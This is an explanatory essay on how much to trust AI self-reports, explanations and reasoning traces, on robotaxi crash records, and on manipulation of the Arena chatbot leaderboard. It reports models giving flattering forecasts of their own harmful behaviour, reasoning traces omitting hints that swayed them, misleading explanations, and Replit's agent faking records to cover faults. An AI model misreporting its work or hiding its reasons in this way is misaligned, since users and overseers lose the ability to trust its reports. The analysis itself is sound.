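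Models did give more favourable predictions when the question named them. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. When they could see the test items, the gap was 9 points. On factual questions, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Their predictions from descriptions alone averaged 19 points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on the test of forbidden tools. An assurance such as "I would never do that" is therefore poor evidence, because models tend to underestimate their own harmful behaviour, which is the error that matters most to the user.

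The three leading models did not do significantly better than the small ones, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The evaluations were also public, so models may have detected that some of them were tests.

### Asking a model why it gave an answer

Users more often ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and the evidence looks better for these explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

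In one of their tasks, a model reads a short profile of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. A second model, acting as the observer, sees this and a similar profile that differs in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts how the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

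normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the observer's 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%.

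The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by a statistically clear but small margin of 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family. Across the five families, the replacement explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own.

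The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, a different model could provide most of the useful content of a self-report. Their results differ on whether the self-report adds anything more, but they asked for different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of how often a model would do something, often something embarrassing, across many situations. Mayne and colleagues asked for reasons for a single decision and tested them on nearly identical cases. A model could have some information about what influenced a particular answer without having any record of its habits.

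The average gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

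Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers, which were also AI models, make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases with the smallest model and in 6–9% with the leading models. People may get less out of an explanation than the AI observers did, since many participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment felt they understood an answer and still misjudged it.

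### How far models can detect their own states

A self-report would be better evidence if the model could examine its own processing before answering. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by changing a model's processing and asking the model about it. To find the pattern of activity for a concept such as all-caps text, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity while it read such text and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity in another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and linked the thought to loudness or shouting.

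In Lindsey's experiments, a model sometimes reported an injected concept before the concept had affected its visible text, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words. But even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that further details in such replies may be made up.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its internal activity, but a researcher could alter that activity to make the model claim a word it hadn't chosen.

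Researchers disagree about what such results show. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained to take risks could describe that tendency when asked. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites other experiments in which a model's apparent advantage at describing itself came largely from its similarity to the models it was compared with. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection, which supports Lindsey's limited claim. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that a model trained to describe its own internal activity has an advantage simply because it already works in that format, while any other model would need a translation.

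Chatbots seem to give unreliable answers to simple questions about their own state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small, freely available models hold conversations and rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9, then compared the ratings with measurements of internal activity linked to each state. Over ten turns, the measurements for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose.

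Asking the question also changed the internal activity it was meant to measure. The models' ratings matched their internal activity after the question much more closely than their activity before it, and even a question about the length of the last reply shifted that activity by a similar amount. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, so leading models may do better, although Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement with size within that range.

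### Whether displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

The reasoning trace that many chatbots display may not be an accurate record of what produced the answer. Researchers test this by planting hints. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the remark influenced it, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the remark.

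*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. It compares this with 1970s psychology experiments in which people confidently attributed their choices to reasons that had not caused them.

A reasoning trace can leave out a decisive influence and still be useful. Mayne and colleagues repeated their analysis with reasoning traces in place of explanations and found that these also help an observer predict the model's behaviour. But traces may be informative about most answers and still omit the influence a user would most want to know about, such as an opinion the user let slip in the question.

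Planted hints are also becoming less useful as a test, because newer models follow them less often. If a model ignores the hint, there is no influence that its reasoning trace should mention, so the test can't show whether the trace is faithful. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. Their own measure partly fills that gap, but only for cases where the model has no obvious incentive to hide its reasons.

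### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train models to report their own faults. Mayne and colleagues cite several attempts to make self-reports more accurate, including *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In that method, a model first answers and then, on request, gives a separate account of any instructions it failed to follow. Training rewards the account only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer, so concealing a fault earns no extra reward.

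Such an admission could be much better evidence than ChatGPT's apology about the giraffe, if the model makes it more often when there is a fault than when there isn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of an agent's jobs contain a serious fault. The agent reports 80% of these faults, but also reports a fault in 5% of the sound jobs. A reported fault would then have a 64% chance of being real, and if the agent reported no fault, the chance of one would fall from 10% to about 2%. If the agent reported a fault in every job, the chance would stay at 10%. A user can't work out these rates from one admission, and would have to rely on the developer or an outside tester for them.

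Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. An agent's admission about a job it has just finished avoids some of these problems, because the evidence is in the conversation and the admission isn't about the model's general habits.

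The flattering forecasts in *Strangers to Themselves* might be a reason to believe a chatbot's admissions and doubt its denials. Believing an admission is sensible when it is an unprompted warning. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* similarly advises users not to trust an answer when the chatbot says it is unsure. But when a user has just accused the chatbot of a mistake, an admission may only be agreement with the user.

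### Self-reports a user can cross-check

The easiest self-reports to check are about work the system has done. If an agent reports that it has saved a file, booked a table or fixed a formula, the user can open the file, ring the restaurant or try the formula. The evidence should come from a source the agent could not have written, because a table full of records or a message that all tests have passed can be as unreliable as the agent's own summary. The Register reports that Replit's agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and that Lemkin accused it of covering up faults with fake data and reports.

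Companies usually describe what a product can do in its documentation. Replit now promises that customers on its basic paid plan can restore a live database to any point in the past seven days, and those on its more expensive plans to any point in the past 28. A user who only reads this is trusting Replit, but can verify it by deleting something unimportant and restoring it, preferably before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

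A user can test a chatbot's explanation as Mayne and colleagues did, by changing the detail that supposedly mattered. Suppose a chatbot recommends one flat over another and gives the shorter commute as its reason. The user can swap the two commuting times and ask again in a new conversation. If the recommendation stays the same, the commute was probably not decisive. The user can also change something the explanation left out, such as a remark about liking the first flat. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so each version needs several tries.

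Users can check a chatbot's promises about its future behaviour in a similar way. To find out whether it backs down under pressure, they can object to a few answers that are certainly right. This shows how it responds in those cases, and a promise to stand firm adds little to that evidence.

Users can't check what a chatbot tells them about the text it learned from, what happens to their data or why its company made a decision. They can look for a statement from the company, which has the records and may face consequences for misrepresenting them. In Grok's case, X published no official explanation.

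## Robotaxi crash records

A passenger who has taken a thousand uneventful rides in a driverless taxi has learned little about its safety, because human drivers seldom crash either. An average human driver would have about a 2% chance of an injury crash over a thousand five-mile rides, based on the human crash rate that the robotaxi company Waymo uses for comparison. Passengers need a much larger record than their own. In the United States, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports.

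### What companies must report

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first ordered 108 companies to report crashes in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers driverless systems and also driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

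The company has five days to report a crash once it learns that

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other unprotected person
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle needed towing (for driverless systems only).

Companies that run driverless cars must also send monthly reports of lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Below $1,000, they must report a crash only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver taps a stopped robotaxi and leaves a small scratch, the company does not have to report it. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) says companies must report even the most minor crashes, but this has not been true since June 2025.

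Companies can ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, or the written description of the crash. In May 2026, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* supported continuing the crash-reporting scheme but objected to letting companies withhold this information, because the descriptions help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

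The order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so the federal data contain crashes but no crash rates.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares all their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places. It takes its methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The latest, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles.

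The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and counted uncertain cases against the driverless cars. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

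| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's analysis) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle (Waymo's analysis) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's analysis) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (IIHS) | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The widely reported 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is based on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. The reduction in injury crashes is much more reliable because it is based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would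 have had more than 1,000.

The IIHS result varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Which human drivers to compare with

In both analyses, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the estimates of the human crash rate differ widely. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS estimates 1.27.

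Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Human crash rates come from police records, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo therefore divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to 1.87. Instead of adjusting the human rate, Teoh and colleagues left out robotaxi crashes that a human driver probably would not have reported.

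Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco. Waymo uses county records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crowded districts have more crashes. The weighting is reasonable in principle, because a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with other downtown traffic. But it also makes Waymo's result look better, and a reader without statistical training can't judge whether Waymo did it well.

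A deliberately harsh comparison would use Waymo's own, higher rate of injury crashes in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, and the IIHS's low human rate of 1.27. Waymo's rate would still be 47% lower. The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage considerably, but I know of no reasonable choice here that removes it.

Robotaxi companies count their own crashed vehicles, so their rates should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not crashes. Police in the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 for the comparison makes robotaxis look nearly 80% worse than they are.

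Both analyses also use the average driver as a benchmark, and that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that it also includes very old cars without modern safety technology. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25 million Waymo miles with those for newer human-driven cars, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe", since a sober and attentive person also does better than average.

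Robotaxis often travel empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well they drive. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing them takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for a run of good answers, a fleet with no deaths can show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than this after

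miles needed = −ln(0.05) / death rate ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover the required distance. Waymo has almost covered it, with a total of 271.3 million miles. It drove about 50 million of those miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, based on the earlier total in Quartz (2026).

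But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal driverless-car crashes in the federal data through the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count it, and each fatal crash raises the mileage required.

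The benchmark also matters here. The IIHS data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice the national figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash instead of every person killed, and partly because it excludes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
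|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for Waymo because it counts vehicles on similar roads. By that standard, 271 million miles would be enough with one fatal crash but not quite enough with two. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

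Measuring the death rate with any precision would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20% of the true rate. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace.

Waymo can fairly claim far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it has driven most, but it can't yet make an equally firm claim about deaths. Its comparison also leaves out freeways and has no data on driving in heavy snow. Waymo pools the miles of every software version it has used, so no one can assume that the newest version is as good as the average.

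### Tesla's missing descriptions

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. It reported its crashes to NHTSA but withheld every crash description as confidential business information until May 2026. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) noted that no other driverless-vehicle operator withheld every description, and that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed accounts.

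Tesla has said little about its reasons for withholding crash descriptions, and it did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about eight reported incidents that may not have involved robotaxis, relies on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for commercial information. Tesla's competitors were publishing their crash descriptions, although a description could conceivably help a competitor.

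Tesla later refiled its old crash reports with the descriptions restored. Electrek counted 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. According to EVwire, most happened at very low speed, none caused a major injury, and several involved another vehicle hitting a stationary Tesla. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving. In one, the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

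The secrecy had therefore hidden facts about injuries that favoured Tesla as well as embarrassing facts about remote drivers. Neither assuming the worst nor trusting Tesla would have given a reader an accurate picture.

Tesla's crash rate remains hard to judge. EVXL put it at 3.5, 4 or nearly 9 times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure assumes that humans crash once every 500,000 miles, which is close to the national rate for crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashed vehicles would lower it to about five. The comparison would still be uneven, because police records omit many of the small bumps that robotaxi companies must report. Tesla's record also reflects a car and a human safety monitor working together, so it can't be compared with Waymo's driverless miles.

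### What a member of the public can check

Anyone can download NHTSA's crash reports and Waymo's files. Waymo's files list each crash's federal report number and the categories Waymo assigned it, so a reader with a spreadsheet can count the injury crashes, divide by the mileage and confirm the rate of 0.67. The files also give the day and location of each crash, which the federal version leaves out.

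The individual reports are easy to read. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo from behind at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. A layperson can see from the report that the Waymo was stopped, and can spot its mistake of placing Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona. A local newspaper or police report might confirm the rest.

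Counting the reports is riskier. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, but companies had often filed several for one crash, and only 977 separate incidents remained. A quarter of those happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or were not really crashes. Of the 736 left, only 159 seemed serious enough for a person to report to the police, less than a tenth of the original number of records.

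Readers have to take other parts of the record on trust. Only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, so the IIHS also had to use the company's mileage figures. The companies also write the crash descriptions. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million the following year. Serious crashes are hard to hide for long because victims, police and insurers also know about them, but readers depend on the regulator to punish companies that try to hide them.

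Crash records, including Waymo's injury figures, also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, November 2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix had worked, after Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses illegally. In July, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

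### Why chatbots have no crash record

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and chatbots have no agreed equivalent of the mile. A company could count messages, conversations or hours of use, but a million messages about recipes carry less risk than a million about medicines. Miles differ in risk too, but Waymo can adjust for location because public agencies record where people drive and crash. Nobody keeps such records of the advice people get from friends, websites or doctors, so chatbots also lack a human benchmark.

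A chatbot's failures are also harder to count than a robotaxi's crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and often an insurance claim, whereas bad advice may go unnoticed. Even when the harm is obvious, it may be unclear whether the chatbot caused it. A company can also publish an account of a collision more easily than a private conversation about an illness.

Public databases of AI failures fill only a small part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects cases largely from news reports. It shows what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because it doesn't record how much people use each product, and popular products get more press coverage. If a chatbot's entries double in a year, the chatbot may have become worse, or its users or press coverage may have doubled.

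Recent laws require some reporting, mostly of extreme events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A wrong answer about a drug dose that harms one user would not normally qualify. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting similar incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but does not create a public register of them.

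Another 2025 California law comes closer to a public count. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the data online. But a company's figure could rise because more of its users were in distress, because it got better at detecting distress, or because it had more users. Readers will not be able to tell which without the number of conversations.

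## Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Because there is no public count of a chatbot's failures, people often rely on its reputation among other users. The best-known measure of that reputation is Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes and drew over 10 million visitors a month. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different model from the one visitors had voted for.

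### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking. This means a famous brand can't sway the vote as it might an ordinary review.

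A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that finds the ratings that best fit all the wins and losses. The gap between two ratings gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, leaving out ties:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

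A model rated 400 points above another should win 91% of the time. With a 100-point gap it should win 64% of the time, and with a 20-point gap 53%, an advantage few users would notice. Two models can therefore be many places apart on a crowded leaderboard and still be almost equally popular.

First place can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in one Arena dataset moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so the result suggests a near tie rather than a useless ranking. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model, the range of places it could hold given the margins of error.

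A high rating means people prefer a model's answers to its rivals' answers, but they may still not be good enough for a particular purpose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but the stronger model in a pair still won about as often in 2024 as before. Voters had become harder to please, probably because newer models had raised their expectations, but they still agreed on which answer was better.

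Any user can vote, but one person's votes can't confirm the ranking. A user would need about 100 votes between the same two models to detect a 100-point gap reliably, and about 2,400 to detect a 20-point gap. Arena also chooses which models to pair in its blind comparisons, so the user could wait a long time to see those two together.

### Two models called Maverick

Meta released Maverick in early April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and advertised its success on Arena. But Meta disclosed in fine print that Arena had tested an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge that Tsai (2025) quotes in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Few users would see there that the tested model differed from the released one.

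On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second to fifth place when Arena adjusted for length and formatting. By 12 April, Arena had ranked the released version 32nd.

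That rank may make the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that many of the score differences were marginal, and that some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at the time on an index that combines many tests, though both this rank and the Arena one are far below second place.

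Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules, and the AI Incident Database keeps a copy of the report.

Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on questions from benchmark tests, which would let the model recall the answers instead of working them out. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called the accusation "simply not true", according to VentureBeat, and blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up. Users can't check his denial because Meta does not publish all of its training data.

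In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the complaint about the experimental model, but it doesn't show that Meta trained on test questions. LeCun was not a close or neutral witness, since he said he had done almost no work on Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start his own company after disagreements with Meta over its AI strategy. However, his account matches what Arena had already published.

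### The best of 27

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could test many variants under code names and publish only the score of the one it chose.

This practice raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating depends partly on which voters and questions a model happens to get, so a company that picks the variant with the highest score will usually pick one that was lucky. The table shows the average effect when the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 10 points. That is roughly the standard error after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents.

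| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | In points | Expected win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 52% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 53% |

The best of 27 would appear to win 53% of its contests when its true rate is 50%. That difference hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal to a company that wants to announce first place, because the leading models often have similar scores.

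Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that this difference was within the margin of error. It was, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting chance differences.

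The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is much closer to the simple calculation above, which gives about 14 points for that case.

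LMArena added that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Suppose a variant's rating is 20 points too high by luck after its first 1,200 votes, and it gets 3,600 more votes after its release. The new votes don't have this bias, so its combined rating will be only about 5 points too high. But new votes don't remove a real difference between variants. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, probably partly because voters preferred one of them. LMArena considers it a good thing when a company's users get the version that voters liked best, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4.

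The paper discloses that some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They accused Arena of giving a few large companies an undisclosed privilege. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. But even if the policy applies to everyone, it favours companies with dozens of variants to test, and the researchers found no academic laboratory testing models privately during the period they studied.

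In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Arena has not adopted this. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. Scores from before a release are preliminary until enough new votes come in. These rules address what Meta did with Maverick. But companies may still test several variants and get the results privately from Arena, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a score belongs to the only variant tested or the best of 27.

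*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research showing that people can also manipulate the votes. Chiang and colleagues described an early defence, a statistical test that compares each voter's choices with earlier votes on the same models and flags unusual patterns. Users have to trust Arena to catch enough of the manipulation.

### What honest votes measure

An honest voter can judge a poem, but may have to judge an answer about a drug interaction by how clear and thorough it seems. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' judgments, so the votes carry information about quality. But *Who Defines "Best"?* warns that the votes reward answers that seem helpful and do little to penalise factual errors.

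In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's own researchers found that length and formatting strongly affected the ranking. They developed an adjustment called style control, which estimates how much voters favour longer and more formatted answers and removes that advantage from the ratings. It has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Someone who opened the leaderboard a month earlier saw the unadjusted ranking, with Maverick in second place.

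The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from the site and finds that they were linked to presentation. An answer with much more bold text than the other (one standard deviation) had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. That equals about 30 points on Arena's scale, more than the best of 27 equally good variants would gain by luck. Allowing for length and vocabulary as well reduced the advantage to 11%, or about 18 points.

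Adjusting for style can greatly change a ranking. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, though it may look more plausible. They compared both rankings with an index of AI capabilities that doesn't use votes. Across 38 models, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 for one adjusted for formatting, too small a difference to favour either.

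Good structure can be part of a good answer. If better models also organise their answers better, the adjustment removes some of their real advantage. To separate the effect of format from that of content, researchers would have to show people the same content in different formats. Steyvers and colleagues did something close to this with explanations, and found that extra length raised trust without helping people spot mistakes. That is a reason to prefer the adjusted ranking for factual questions, though their experiment did not involve choosing between two answers.

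A model can't memorise Arena's test because visitors keep asking new questions, but a company can still train it to suit the voters. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI system judges ArenaHard, so the result can't establish how people would vote. ArenaHard scores have closely matched Arena scores in the past, but they may not for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that companies can tune a model to this kind of test than of how many leaderboard places they would gain.

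### Selling to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns its money from the kind of companies it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its visitors' votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December figure. Some of the companies it ranks have also invested in it, according to TechCrunch (2026).

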